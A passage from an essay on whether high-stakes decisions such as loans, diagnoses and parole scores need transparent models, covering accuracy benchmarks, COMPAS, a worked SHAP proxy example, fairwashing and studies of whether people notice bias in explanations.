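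The set of models that predict about equally well tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, that is, when people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two borrowers may have the same age, income and balance, yet only one may fall ill and stop paying. A model that knows only those three facts cannot tell them apart, however complicated it is. Noise also makes complicated models do worse on new cases, because they fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts then turn to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

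The argument holds only when there is a lot of noise and a class of simple models can approximate the complicated ones. Even then, an accurate simple model is likely but not guaranteed, and someone still has to find it. Such a model is also simple in a mathematical sense, so a refused applicant may find its smoother curve no clearer than a wiggly one.

### Rudin's case for transparent models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She also argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She writes that complicated methods often have no significant advantage when the inputs are structured and meaningful. For example, a three-rule model based on age, sex and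 past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs.

Her main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can't be completely faithful to the model. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, one applicant in ten gets a false explanation, and nobody can tell which applicants those are.

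This argument works well against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but less well against a single counterfactual. The bank can test the statement "with $14,000 in your account, we would have approved the loan" by running the black box again with the balance changed, and the statement may be exactly true. Rudin doubts the value of counterfactuals for other reasons, including that the smallest change to the inputs may mean different things for different people.

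She also makes the practical objection that loan officers find it hard to combine an opaque score with outside information about an applicant. Long forms also invite mistakes. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would force developers to try those methods. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a reported number, whereas the stricter one requires someone to search for an interpretable alternative.

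By contrast, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, call restricting developers to transparent models "often a severe limitation", though they accept that these models are as accurate as opaque ones in some applications. They prefer methods that explain any model from the outside, which leave developers free to choose the model. The two sides disagree about how often a trade-off occurs and how large it is, but neither holds that it always or never occurs.

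### What the gap has been in practice

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), measured both accuracy and human understanding on two public policy problems. One was predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer tutoring. The other was predicting which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. They assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of the students and the assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision in the top 25%, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that the model ranked highest.

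| Problem | Measure | Best black box | Best transparent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students | Precision in top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses | Precision in top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The two models perform almost equally well on three of the four comparisons. On the fourth, assessors using the black box would visit about 70 more houses that really were above the price for every 1,000 on their list. The models can therefore look equal or clearly unequal, depending on whether the user cares about all cases or only those at the top.

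Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one black box and one transparent model, in random order, and tried to predict each model's output for a given case and name its most important input. On average, people did no better with the transparent models and rated them as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the question at the top was the most important, which was not always true.

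This is a real problem for anyone who assumes that a transparent form guarantees understanding, but it is weaker evidence that black boxes are just as understandable. All participants, including those shown a black box, received a list of how important each input was to the model overall, so nobody saw only a score. Participants spent only nine or ten minutes on the survey, and some misread the second task and looked for the input that mattered most in the case before them. The black box in the survey was a random forest, whose precision on houses was 0.78, the same as the decision tree's. The survey did not test whether people could follow the model that reached 0.85.

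A more recent comparison found a modest gap. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) trained four kinds of black box and two transparent models on public datasets, with 20 random splits into training and test cases. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with a smooth curve for each input and 0.883 for a linear model. Replacing straight lines with curves closed half the gap, which supports Rudin's complaint that linear models are the wrong standard for judging what readable models can do.

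The 0.017 gap in AUC between the transparent and black-box models is specific to the methods and datasets tested. AUC applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, which left eight datasets, on subjects such as tumours, spam and wine. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two possible values, so the comparison includes no loans. The black-box figure is an average of four methods, so the gap may be larger for the best of them. But the additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs, and adding some might have narrowed the gap.

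Even an AUC gap as small as 0.017 can matter to a large lender and its applicants. It means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of one borrower who repays and one who defaults, the black box puts 17 more in the right order than the additive model does. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default, and it sets its threshold so that it refuses 90 of the 900 who would repay. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the black box would catch about 75 of the 100 defaulters, and the additive model about 70. To catch 75 with the additive model, the bank would have to refuse about 25 more people who would have repaid.

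Selbæk and Hammer think their results weigh somewhat against Rudin's view. They built a simple predictor from SHAP explanations of the black boxes, and it scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model. On their reading, a bank that used such explanations could keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what a transparent model would have shown. But they attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between inputs, which explanations of this kind cannot convey. When the black box classifies an applicant correctly and the additive model does not, the explanation may therefore leave out what made the difference. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their score cannot measure whether people understand an explanation or whether it would help someone contest a decision.

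Interactions between variables probably explain much of why the accuracy gap differs between datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when complicated interactions dominate, though they remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every possible outcome equal weight. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree scored 0.015 below the best black box on one dataset and 0.19 below it on another.

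The same test included XNNTab, a new type of neural network that its inventors class as fully interpretable. It came within 0.02 of the best black box on six of the seven datasets and trailed by 0.064 on the other. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes another network, with readable effects for each input, that performs comparably to its opaque counterpart. In both cases, the inventors tested their own network. A loan applicant, or even a loan officer, might not find such a network any easier to follow than the models it competes with.

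*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent benchmark, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets but included no black boxes. When the task was to predict a number, boosted additive models and a method that searches for short formulas clearly did best, and linear models did worst. When the answer was yes or no, as in lending, the additive models led only slightly and the other methods' results mostly overlapped. No measured feature of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. Without black boxes for comparison, these results cannot settle whether interpretability reduces accuracy, but they suggest that a bank that tries one transparent model and finds it too inaccurate has not learned much about the others.

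### Images, language and large models

The case against a trade-off is weakest for data that doesn't come in tables, such as images and text. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so a short rule or a set of curves has little to work with. Rudin accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate image recognition and language, and she attributes this to the low noise in these problems. If a photograph shows a chair, the right label is always "chair", so a more powerful model can keep improving where a lending model would stop.

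This explanation fits images better than language. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and that outcome is noisy because many words could reasonably follow "the bank refused the". Yet no small transparent model predicts nearly as well as a large one. The more likely reason is that the other condition of the Rashomon argument fails, because nobody knows of a class of simple models that can approximate these networks.

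Grote and Buchholz suggest that in some of these areas the choice is still easy. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is opaque, but scientists can treat its outputs as hypotheses and test them in the laboratory, so accuracy comes first. The choice is harder for medical images, because a doctor needs both a correct diagnosis and some idea of when to distrust it. One type of network compares parts of a scan with typical examples it has learned and shows the doctor which parts it matched. On breast lesions, such a network came close to the best accuracy available. Grote and Buchholz admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, because the doctor can see which example the network matched but cannot follow the calculation behind the match.

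Another compromise is to use a transparent model only where it works. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, train trees that answer some cases themselves and pass the rest to a black box. The training balances two quantities,

error rate + *λ* × share of cases passed on,

where a larger *λ* makes the tree keep more cases. In a test on photographs of birds, a tree with at most eight levels of questions matched the accuracy of a model that used a neural network for the same step, and it explained its answers for 57% of the images. Its questions concerned features that a person could name, but a separate and possibly complicated model had to detect those features first.

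A lender could use the same design, and every applicant could at least learn whether the tree or the black box had made the decision. But the cases the tree handles badly would go to the black box, and these may well involve people with unusual records. Those applicants would get a more accurate decision than the tree's, but no reasons for it.

### What a transparent model costs to build

Rudin concedes that transparent models often take more work. The computer has to find a model that is both accurate and small, for example by minimising

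error rate + *λ* × number of rules.

With *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces error on the training data by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list of rules is hard because even a fairly small dataset allows far too many lists to check one by one. The algorithm that produced the three-rule model for rearrest used mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them, and finished in under a minute. Some methods are slower; Billa and colleagues found that models designed to be compact took significantly longer to train.

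People's time is probably the larger expense. Someone who knows the field has to decide what would make a model readable there and build inputs its users understand. Many organisations have no analysts with this training. Sellers also have little reason to pay for this work, since a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but can hardly charge for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin argues that, when the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than an analyst.

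The effort of making a model readable may also improve its accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could comment on a readable model, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved the predictions more than changing the method would have. Benchmarks don't measure this improvement because they run every method once on already prepared data. They also leave out the engineers' hours, so they understate both the benefit of a readable model and the work it requires.

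### Accepting lower accuracy in medicine

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that patients might do better with a transparent model than with a more accurate opaque one. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that experts often reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results, especially when the system seems opaque.

A simple calculation shows how this could outweigh a gap in accuracy. Let a doctor working alone be right in a share *h* of cases, let the model be right in a share *m*, and let the doctor follow the model in a share *a* of cases, regardless of whether it is right. The share of correct diagnoses is then

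*am* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. If in half of her cases she uses the diagnosis from a black box that is 95% accurate, 87.5% of her diagnoses will be correct. If in four-fifths of her cases she uses the diagnosis from a transparent model that is 92% accurate, 89.6% will be correct.

The reliabilist Alex John London objects that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so anyone who does owes some concrete assurance that the benefits make up for this. The calculation provides none, because its result depends on invented figures for how often doctors follow each kind of model. Another remedy might be training or experience. If either led the doctor to follow the black box in four-fifths of her cases too, 92% of her diagnoses would be correct, which is better than either of the other results. It is also uncertain whether people use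 readable models better. Grote and Buchholz describe experiments in which people with simpler models failed to correct the models' mistakes or became overconfident, though they caution that the participants were mostly not experts.

Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate model may sometimes be better. They reject a blanket rule favouring accuracy as firmly as London rejects one favouring simplicity. Their position seems right, but it means a hospital has to compare how patients fare under each model, which is much harder than comparing test scores.

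The argument also applies only partly to lending. A patient and her doctor both want the correct diagnosis, and in a study with citizens' juries, people were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. A bank and a loan applicant, however, want different things. If the bank adopts a clearer but less accurate model and tightens its threshold to avoid extra defaults, the applicants who lose out are those who would have repaid. They would at least be better able to see why the bank refused them.

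## Can explanations reveal unfair decisions?

If the refused applicant can see why the bank turned her down, she may also be able to judge whether the reason was fair. Fairness is probably the most common reason people give for wanting interpretability, because a model can be accurate and still be unfair. It may reproduce past discrimination. If a company's managers spent twenty years rejecting women, a model that learns to predict their decisions will do well on held-out cases by rejecting women too. A model can also be unfair because its developers trained it on a poor stand-in for the real goal. Testing on old records catches neither problem, because the records supply the answers the model is scored against.

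### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin compared with three simple rules, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people from one Florida county and checked who had reoffended within two years. Among defendants who had not reoffended, 45% of the Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those who had reoffended, 48% of the white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of the Black defendants.

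Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same for everyone. Roughly six in ten defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, whether they were Black or white. Both sides' figures were correct. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that several standard definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once when the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

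Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 70% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly, which is 30% of those who would have stayed out of trouble. In the second it flags 300 people, 90 of them wrongly, which is only 13%. In general, if a share *p* of a group reoffends, the tool flags a share *r* of the reoffenders, and a share *q* of the people it flags reoffend, then the share of harmless people it flags is

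*r* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *r* and *q* equal for both groups, the result must be higher wherever *p* is higher.

The argument over COMPAS was about whose errors matter, so people could have it without seeing the formula, and publishing the formula would not have ended it. But the formula was a trade secret, which kept people from checking other things. For example, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a high COMPAS score. He found that an official had answered one of the questions about him wrongly, but he could not show how much that answer affected his score without knowing its weight.

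Because the formula was secret, outsiders also could not check what part race played in the scores. ProPublica fitted its own equation to them and found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that this does not show that COMPAS depended on race other than through those two factors. If COMPAS treated age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's equation did, race could seem to matter only because the Black defendants were younger on average.

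### Health costs in place of health needs

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, and they used cost as a measure of need.

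Health costs and health needs differ because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care. At the score for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they tried a target that combined health with cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%.

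A feature attribution would probably not have exposed the disparity. A patient might have learned from it that low past spending reduced her score, which would have been true and sounded reasonable. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the scores with records of illness, and traced its cause because they knew what the algorithm predicted. This fits Krishnan's doubts about the need for interpretability, but few outsiders get such good records or learn so much about a commercial product's design.

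### What SHAP shows when a postcode carries the bias

The hospital algorithm could disadvantage Black patients without using race because other information in the records varied with race. Researchers use the term "proxy" for an input that carries information about a protected trait. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, the length of a credit history for age, and the university someone attended for gender. Scholars disagree about when using a proxy amounts to discrimination. Some look for a statistical association, others for a causal link or intent.

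A hypothetical lender illustrates how a proxy appears in a feature attribution. The lender starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 10 for a clean repayment history, and subtracts 15 for living in district D. Half the applicants belong to one ethnic group and half to another. District D is home to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. In both groups, 60% of applicants have a clean history, whether or not they live in D.

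SHAP treats the inputs as players who join a team one at a time, and gives each input its average effect on the score over every possible order of joining. For an input *j* and a person *x*, the attribution is

Φⱼ(*x*) = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* with *j*) − *v*(*J*) ].

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *J* of inputs that leaves out *j*, including the empty set. *v*(*J*) is the average score when the inputs in *J* are set to this person's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. The fraction with the factorials is the share of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*.

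A resident of D with a clean history scores 50 + 10 − 15 = 45. With two inputs, we need to work out only four averages.

| Inputs fixed at her values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.5 |
| District | 41 |
| Repayment history | 52.5 |
| Both | 45 |

Adding her postcode district first lowers the average from 48.5 to 41. Adding it second lowers the average from 52.5 to 45. Its attribution is therefore −7.5 in either order. The same steps give +4 for her repayment history, and the starting average plus the two attributions equals her score: 48.5 − 7.5 + 4 = 45.

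If a model adds up a separate term for each input, an input's SHAP value is just its term minus the average of that term. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives this known result. Half of all applicants live in D, so the average district term is −7.5, and the SHAP value for her district is −15 − (−7.5) = −7.5.

The explanation gives ethnic group no attribution because it is not an input. Yet the district rule takes an average of 12 points from the first group and 3 from the second, which leaves the groups 9 points apart. The explanation is entirely faithful to the formula, but the resident of D cannot tell from it that her group does worse unless she also knows who lives in D.

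Even the size of the attribution can mislead her. The penalty is 15 points, which she would regain by moving out of the district. SHAP reports half of that because it compares her with an average applicant, whose score includes half of the penalty. If 90% of applicants lived in D, her attribution would shrink to −1.5, although the penalty would still be 15 points.

An auditor who has everyone's attributions and knows everyone's group can trace the whole gap between the groups to the postcode. The average postcode attribution is −4.5 in the first group and +4.5 in the second, and the difference of 9 points equals the gap. This works neatly because the formula is additive, and it requires information about ethnicity that no single applicant's explanation contains.

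### Complicated models and dishonest explanations

The resident of D can draw sound conclusions from her attribution if she knows that the formula is a short sum. Günther and colleagues ask what people can conclude about a model that might be complicated. They start with the set of models that the recipient considers possible. Her own score rules out some, leaving a set *P*. The explanation may rule out more, leaving a smaller set *E*. They call the explanation informative if there is some chance that, for a random sample of other cases, *E* allows fewer patterns of predictions than *P*. Otherwise, she has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats any sample of other people.

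They prove that SHAP passes this test for decision trees of limited depth but fails it for trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact input value with hers. A deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants in their own tiny region and give them any score without changing her SHAP values. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help. SHAP fails even for additive models if the separate terms can be arbitrarily jagged, because knowing the effect of an income of exactly $50,000 then doesn't help predict the effect of an income of $50,100.

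This standard is severe because it depends on what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues still accept that explanations can help people explore data or debug code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. A real lender's trees also have limited depth, but the applicant would have to know the limit for this to help.

All of this assumes an honest lender. SHAP and similar methods feed a model artificial cases and record how its output changes. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can exploit this with a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones, much as some diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Aïvodji and colleagues described a related practice they called fairwashing, in which a company defends an unfair black box by presenting a simpler, fairer model as its explanation.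 *Characterizing the Risk of Fairwashing* found that such an explanation can also rationalise decisions about people it was not built for and transfer to other black boxes, which suggests that fairwashing will be difficult to detect. But fairwashing does not change the decisions, so someone who can count approvals and refusals by group may still find the disparity.

An honest explanation may also be less faithful for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested explanations that imitate a black box with a simpler model. They used data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the American justice system, with two kinds of black box and four explanation methods. The simpler model matched the black box significantly more often for some demographic groups than for others. An overall figure can hide such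 a gap. Suppose the simpler model matches the black box for 97% of a majority group that makes up nine-tenths of applicants, and for 77% of the rest. It then matches for 95% of applicants overall, but nearly a quarter of the minority receive reasons for a decision other than the one they were given. Balagopalan and colleagues found that training methods designed for robustness narrowed the gaps in some settings, and they recommend telling users about any that remain.

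*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found no clear link between how faithful an explanation is and how well it exposes bias in models that detect hate speech. For racial bias in online comments, explanations that averaged the parts of a word's influence sometimes scored better on faithfulness than explanations that measured its overall size, but they were consistently worse at identifying bias. The likely reason is that researchers measure faithfulness by hiding words and seeing how much the prediction changes, but measure this kind of bias by replacing one social group with another in the text.

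El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, also found that a model's explanations can change without its decisions becoming fairer. They trained a language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and tried to make it less reliant on stereotypes. In all five training runs, SHAP became worse at picking out words that were enough to reproduce the model's predictions. The disparities between demographic groups did not shrink, so an auditor who took the change in the explanations as a sign of a change in fairness would have been wrong.

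### Do people notice bias when they see an explanation?

An explanation reveals unfairness only if somebody recognises it. In an early experiment, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed more than 160 online workers four kinds of explanation for predictions about reoffending, based on the COMPAS data. According to the summary in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), explanations of single cases, such as the outcomes of similar people, helped the workers notice that the model treated some cases differently from others. More general explanations of how the model worked made people more confident that they understood it and made it seem fairer.

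Goyal and colleagues then asked whether people can spot bias that works through a proxy. They took real loan records and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that women were less likely than men to have repaid on time. One model used gender as an input. Another used the borrower's university instead, and marked down people from women's colleges. Each of the 350 participants judged five men and five women applying for loans, with help from one of these models. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant.

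When the chart included gender, people were more likely to say that the model was unfair. When it included the university, the chart made no significant difference to their view. But participants who saw charts made less equal decisions with both models, because they accepted fewer women. Their written reasons suggest how this happened. Without a chart, participants judged the universities for themselves, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With a chart, some adopted the model's view and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The charts also made participants more accurate, as one would expect when the records themselves contain the bias.

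Participants without a chart saw only the decisions, which gave them almost no evidence of bias. If a model approved each of five men and five women by tossing a coin, it would approve more men than women about 38% of the time. Participants with a chart could find the bias only by reading the inputs and recognising one of them as suspect.

Between two rounds of ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model favoured men, and also told some of them which universities were associated with women. People who had the university charts then rated the model as less fair and accepted more women, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But their decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people given neither a chart nor a warning, so the warning seems mainly to have undone the harm caused by the chart.

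In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) varied the explanations people saw while keeping the model's recommendations the same. They asked 600 laypeople to say whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid a small bonus for each correct answer. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all six followed a gender stereotype by calling a woman professor a teacher or a man teacher a professor. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband".

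Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time with no explanation, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered words. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%. Yet on a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the model's fairness at an average of 3.53 with the job-related words and 2.54 with the gendered words, although its recommendations were identical.

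The highlighting did affect who was misjudged. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the men. Highlighting gendered words narrowed this gap from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7. That made the decisions fairer by one common measure, but participants made the mistake more often about men as well as less often about women. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. Participants who thought the model unfair rejected more of its advice, but they rejected good and bad advice in about the same proportion. If the bias had worked through words that seemed relevant to the job, the same habit of judging the model by its highlighted words would have led people to trust it.

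In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. The 83 participants each saw eight candidates. Some saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction, while others also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and details of similar candidates. The extra information was true but irrelevant to how the model made its predictions.

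Participants with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% for the rest, and trusted it more than those with the least. Nobody worked out the rule. Among those with the least information, 12 of 28 raised a concern about race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out any measure of which inputs mattered, so the study did not test SHAP, which would have ranked race and gender highest. The study does show that a company can make a discriminatory model look respectable without falsifying anything.

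Some results are more encouraging. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 survey of user studies, reports one experiment in which people identified discriminatory decisions with 88.9% accuracy and described the bias correctly 66.7% of the time. People in Goyal's and Schoeffer's experiments also reacted when gender was plainly visible, but they mostly failed to recognise a proxy or to turn their suspicion into better decisions.

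Professionals may not do better. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one.

### Counting outcomes instead

A direct statistical test compares outcomes between groups without examining the model's reasons. Suppose the invented lender approves everyone with at least 40 points. It refuses only residents of D without a clean history, who score 35. They make up 32% of the first ethnic group and 8% of the second, so the approval rates are 68% and 92%. The first group's rate is 74% of the second's. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 80% is evidence of adverse impact. The test can detect this disparity even if no one suspects the postcode, and with thousands of applicants, chance is not a plausible explanation.

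The test requires data on who belongs to which group, which lenders often don't record. Analysts may have to estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses, so they use proxies too. The result also depends on what they choose to compare. ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite conclusions from the same records, and the hospital algorithm would have passed a comparison of its scores with costs. A company can also game the test by training models until one happens to pass.

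A difference in approval rates does not show that a lender has held one group to a higher standard, since the groups may differ in how likely they are to repay. Analysts therefore sometimes use an outcome test, which compares repayment among the people the lender approved. If approved borrowers from one group repay more often, the lender may have held that group to a higher standard. But this test can also mislead. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In each of two groups, half of the approved borrowers have an 80% chance. The other half have an 84% chance in the first group and a 100% chance in the second. The second group repays more often, 90% against 82%, although both groups faced the same standard.

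*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) found in simulations that the standard outcome test often errs in this way, and sometimes indicates discrimination against the group that the decision-makers favoured. The paper's test was almost always inconclusive when there was no discrimination, as it should be, but it detects real discrimination less often when the groups' underlying rates differ more.

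Explanations can reveal unequal treatment that such tests miss. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are alike except for their protected group. The lender approves both, but its model deducts more for one applicant's debt and adds more for the other's income. If differences like these cancel out on average, the groups' approval rates will match, but a heavily indebted member of the first group may be refused a loan that an otherwise identical member of the second would get. A finer statistical test could catch this by comparing applicants with similar debts, but only if someone thought to divide them that way. An attribution can suggest where to look. For example, if it shows a deduction for a recent change of address, an auditor might check how the model treats recent immigrants.

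Explanations can also suggest where a disparity comes from. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes biases that a system itself produces from those that reflect wider inequality. The district penalty might come from an error in the lender's data, or residents of D might really default more often because they have less secure jobs. These causes would need different remedies, but the attribution would be −7.5 in either case. Somebody would still have to investigate the district, much as the pneumonia researchers had to ask the doctors about asthma.

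FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a study of consumer lending, reports that some explanation tools reliably identified inputs that matter for fair lending analysis, even in complex models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which draws on the same research, reports that removing the inputs named as drivers of disparity did not produce less discriminatory models and often made predictions much worse. One possible reason is that other inputs may stand in for those removed. If the invented lender deleted the district and retrained its model, the model might instead penalize applicants who use the same bank branch as most residents of D.

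Automated tools that searched through many alternative models did improve the fairness measures. In principle, such a search could succeed even if nobody understood any of the models, provided the lender knew who belonged to which group. Lenders may have little reason to run one without legal pressure. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) treats the long history of American fair lending programmes as evidence that the design of regulation shapes how companies test for discrimination. A refused applicant cannot run the search herself, because she does not have the lender's other decisions.

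## What do laypeople want to know, and what do they take from an explanation?

The refused applicant has only the bank's letter to go on. For the letter to help her, the bank needs some idea of what she wants to know and what she is likely to conclude from it.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to one another. Miller thought AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a layperson. According to the survey, people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes rather than all of them. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. An explanation is also a social exchange, so a good one depends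 on what the listener already believes.

### Rewriting one refusal letter

Suppose the bank's model is a short formula. It gives two points for every $1,000 in an applicant's account, one point for every $1,000 of yearly income and a quarter of a point for every year of age. The bank approves anyone with at least 86 points. The applicant has $4,000 in her account, earns $50,000 and is 32, so she scores 8 + 50 + 8 = 66.

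A complete letter could show this calculation in three lines, though for a real model it might need hundreds. Even with the short version, she would still have to find the answer to her question among the numbers. This is why Miller does not count a list of causes as an explanation.

Her question, "Why did you refuse me?", can mean several things, depending on what she expected instead. Miller calls that expected outcome the foil, and what actually happened the fact. People often leave the foil unstated, but each foil requires a different explanation in the letter.

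| What she may mean | What the bank could write |
|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? | "With $14,000 in your account, you would have had enough points." |
| Why did you refuse me when you approved my colleague? | "Your colleague has the same age and income as you, but $15,000 in her account." |
| Why did you refuse me now when you approved me last year? | "Last year you had $16,000 in your account." |

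The bank couldn't send the letter about the colleague for privacy reasons, but it could describe a typical approved customer instead. None of the three would help if the applicant wanted to know why the bank hadn't offered her a smaller loan, because a low balance could be a reason either to refuse her or to offer her less. Still, Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about simulatability) in also seeing contrast as an opportunity, because the bank only has to find what differs between two cases.

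The letter about the $14,000 is also selective, since it names a single cause. Other letters of this kind would be equally true. The applicant would also have reached 86 points with her present balance and an income of $70,000, or with $9,000 in her account and an income of $60,000. The bank chooses which to mention. If she is about to get a raise and has no way to save, a letter about the $70,000 income would probably have been more useful to her.

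Here selectivity conflicts with completeness. Leaving her age out of the letter seems reasonable, since she would have had to be 112 for age alone to make up the difference. But the formula still gives a 72-year-old ten points more than it gives her. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) describes a fictional retiree, Jane, who is refused a loan and wonders whether her age was the reason. Someone with that suspicion wants to hear about age even if it made no difference in her case. And if every letter gives the balance as the reason, thousands of customers could each receive a true and sensible explanation without learning that the formula favours older people.

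The bank's interests may also influence the selection. Miller notes that the person explaining may want to persuade while the listener wants to understand. He even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act positively. A lender could use that suggestion to defend almost any letter that keeps complaints down.

People's preference for causes over probabilities creates another difficulty. "Customers with low balances default more often" may be true, but the applicant can reply that she has never missed a payment. "With so little in your account, you might miss payments if you lost your job" is more satisfying because it gives a cause, but the bank may not know whether that cause is the right one. Its model learned only that low balances and defaults go together, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma and survival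 go together. A bank that wants its letter to sound causal can easily end up justifying the refusal instead of explaining it.

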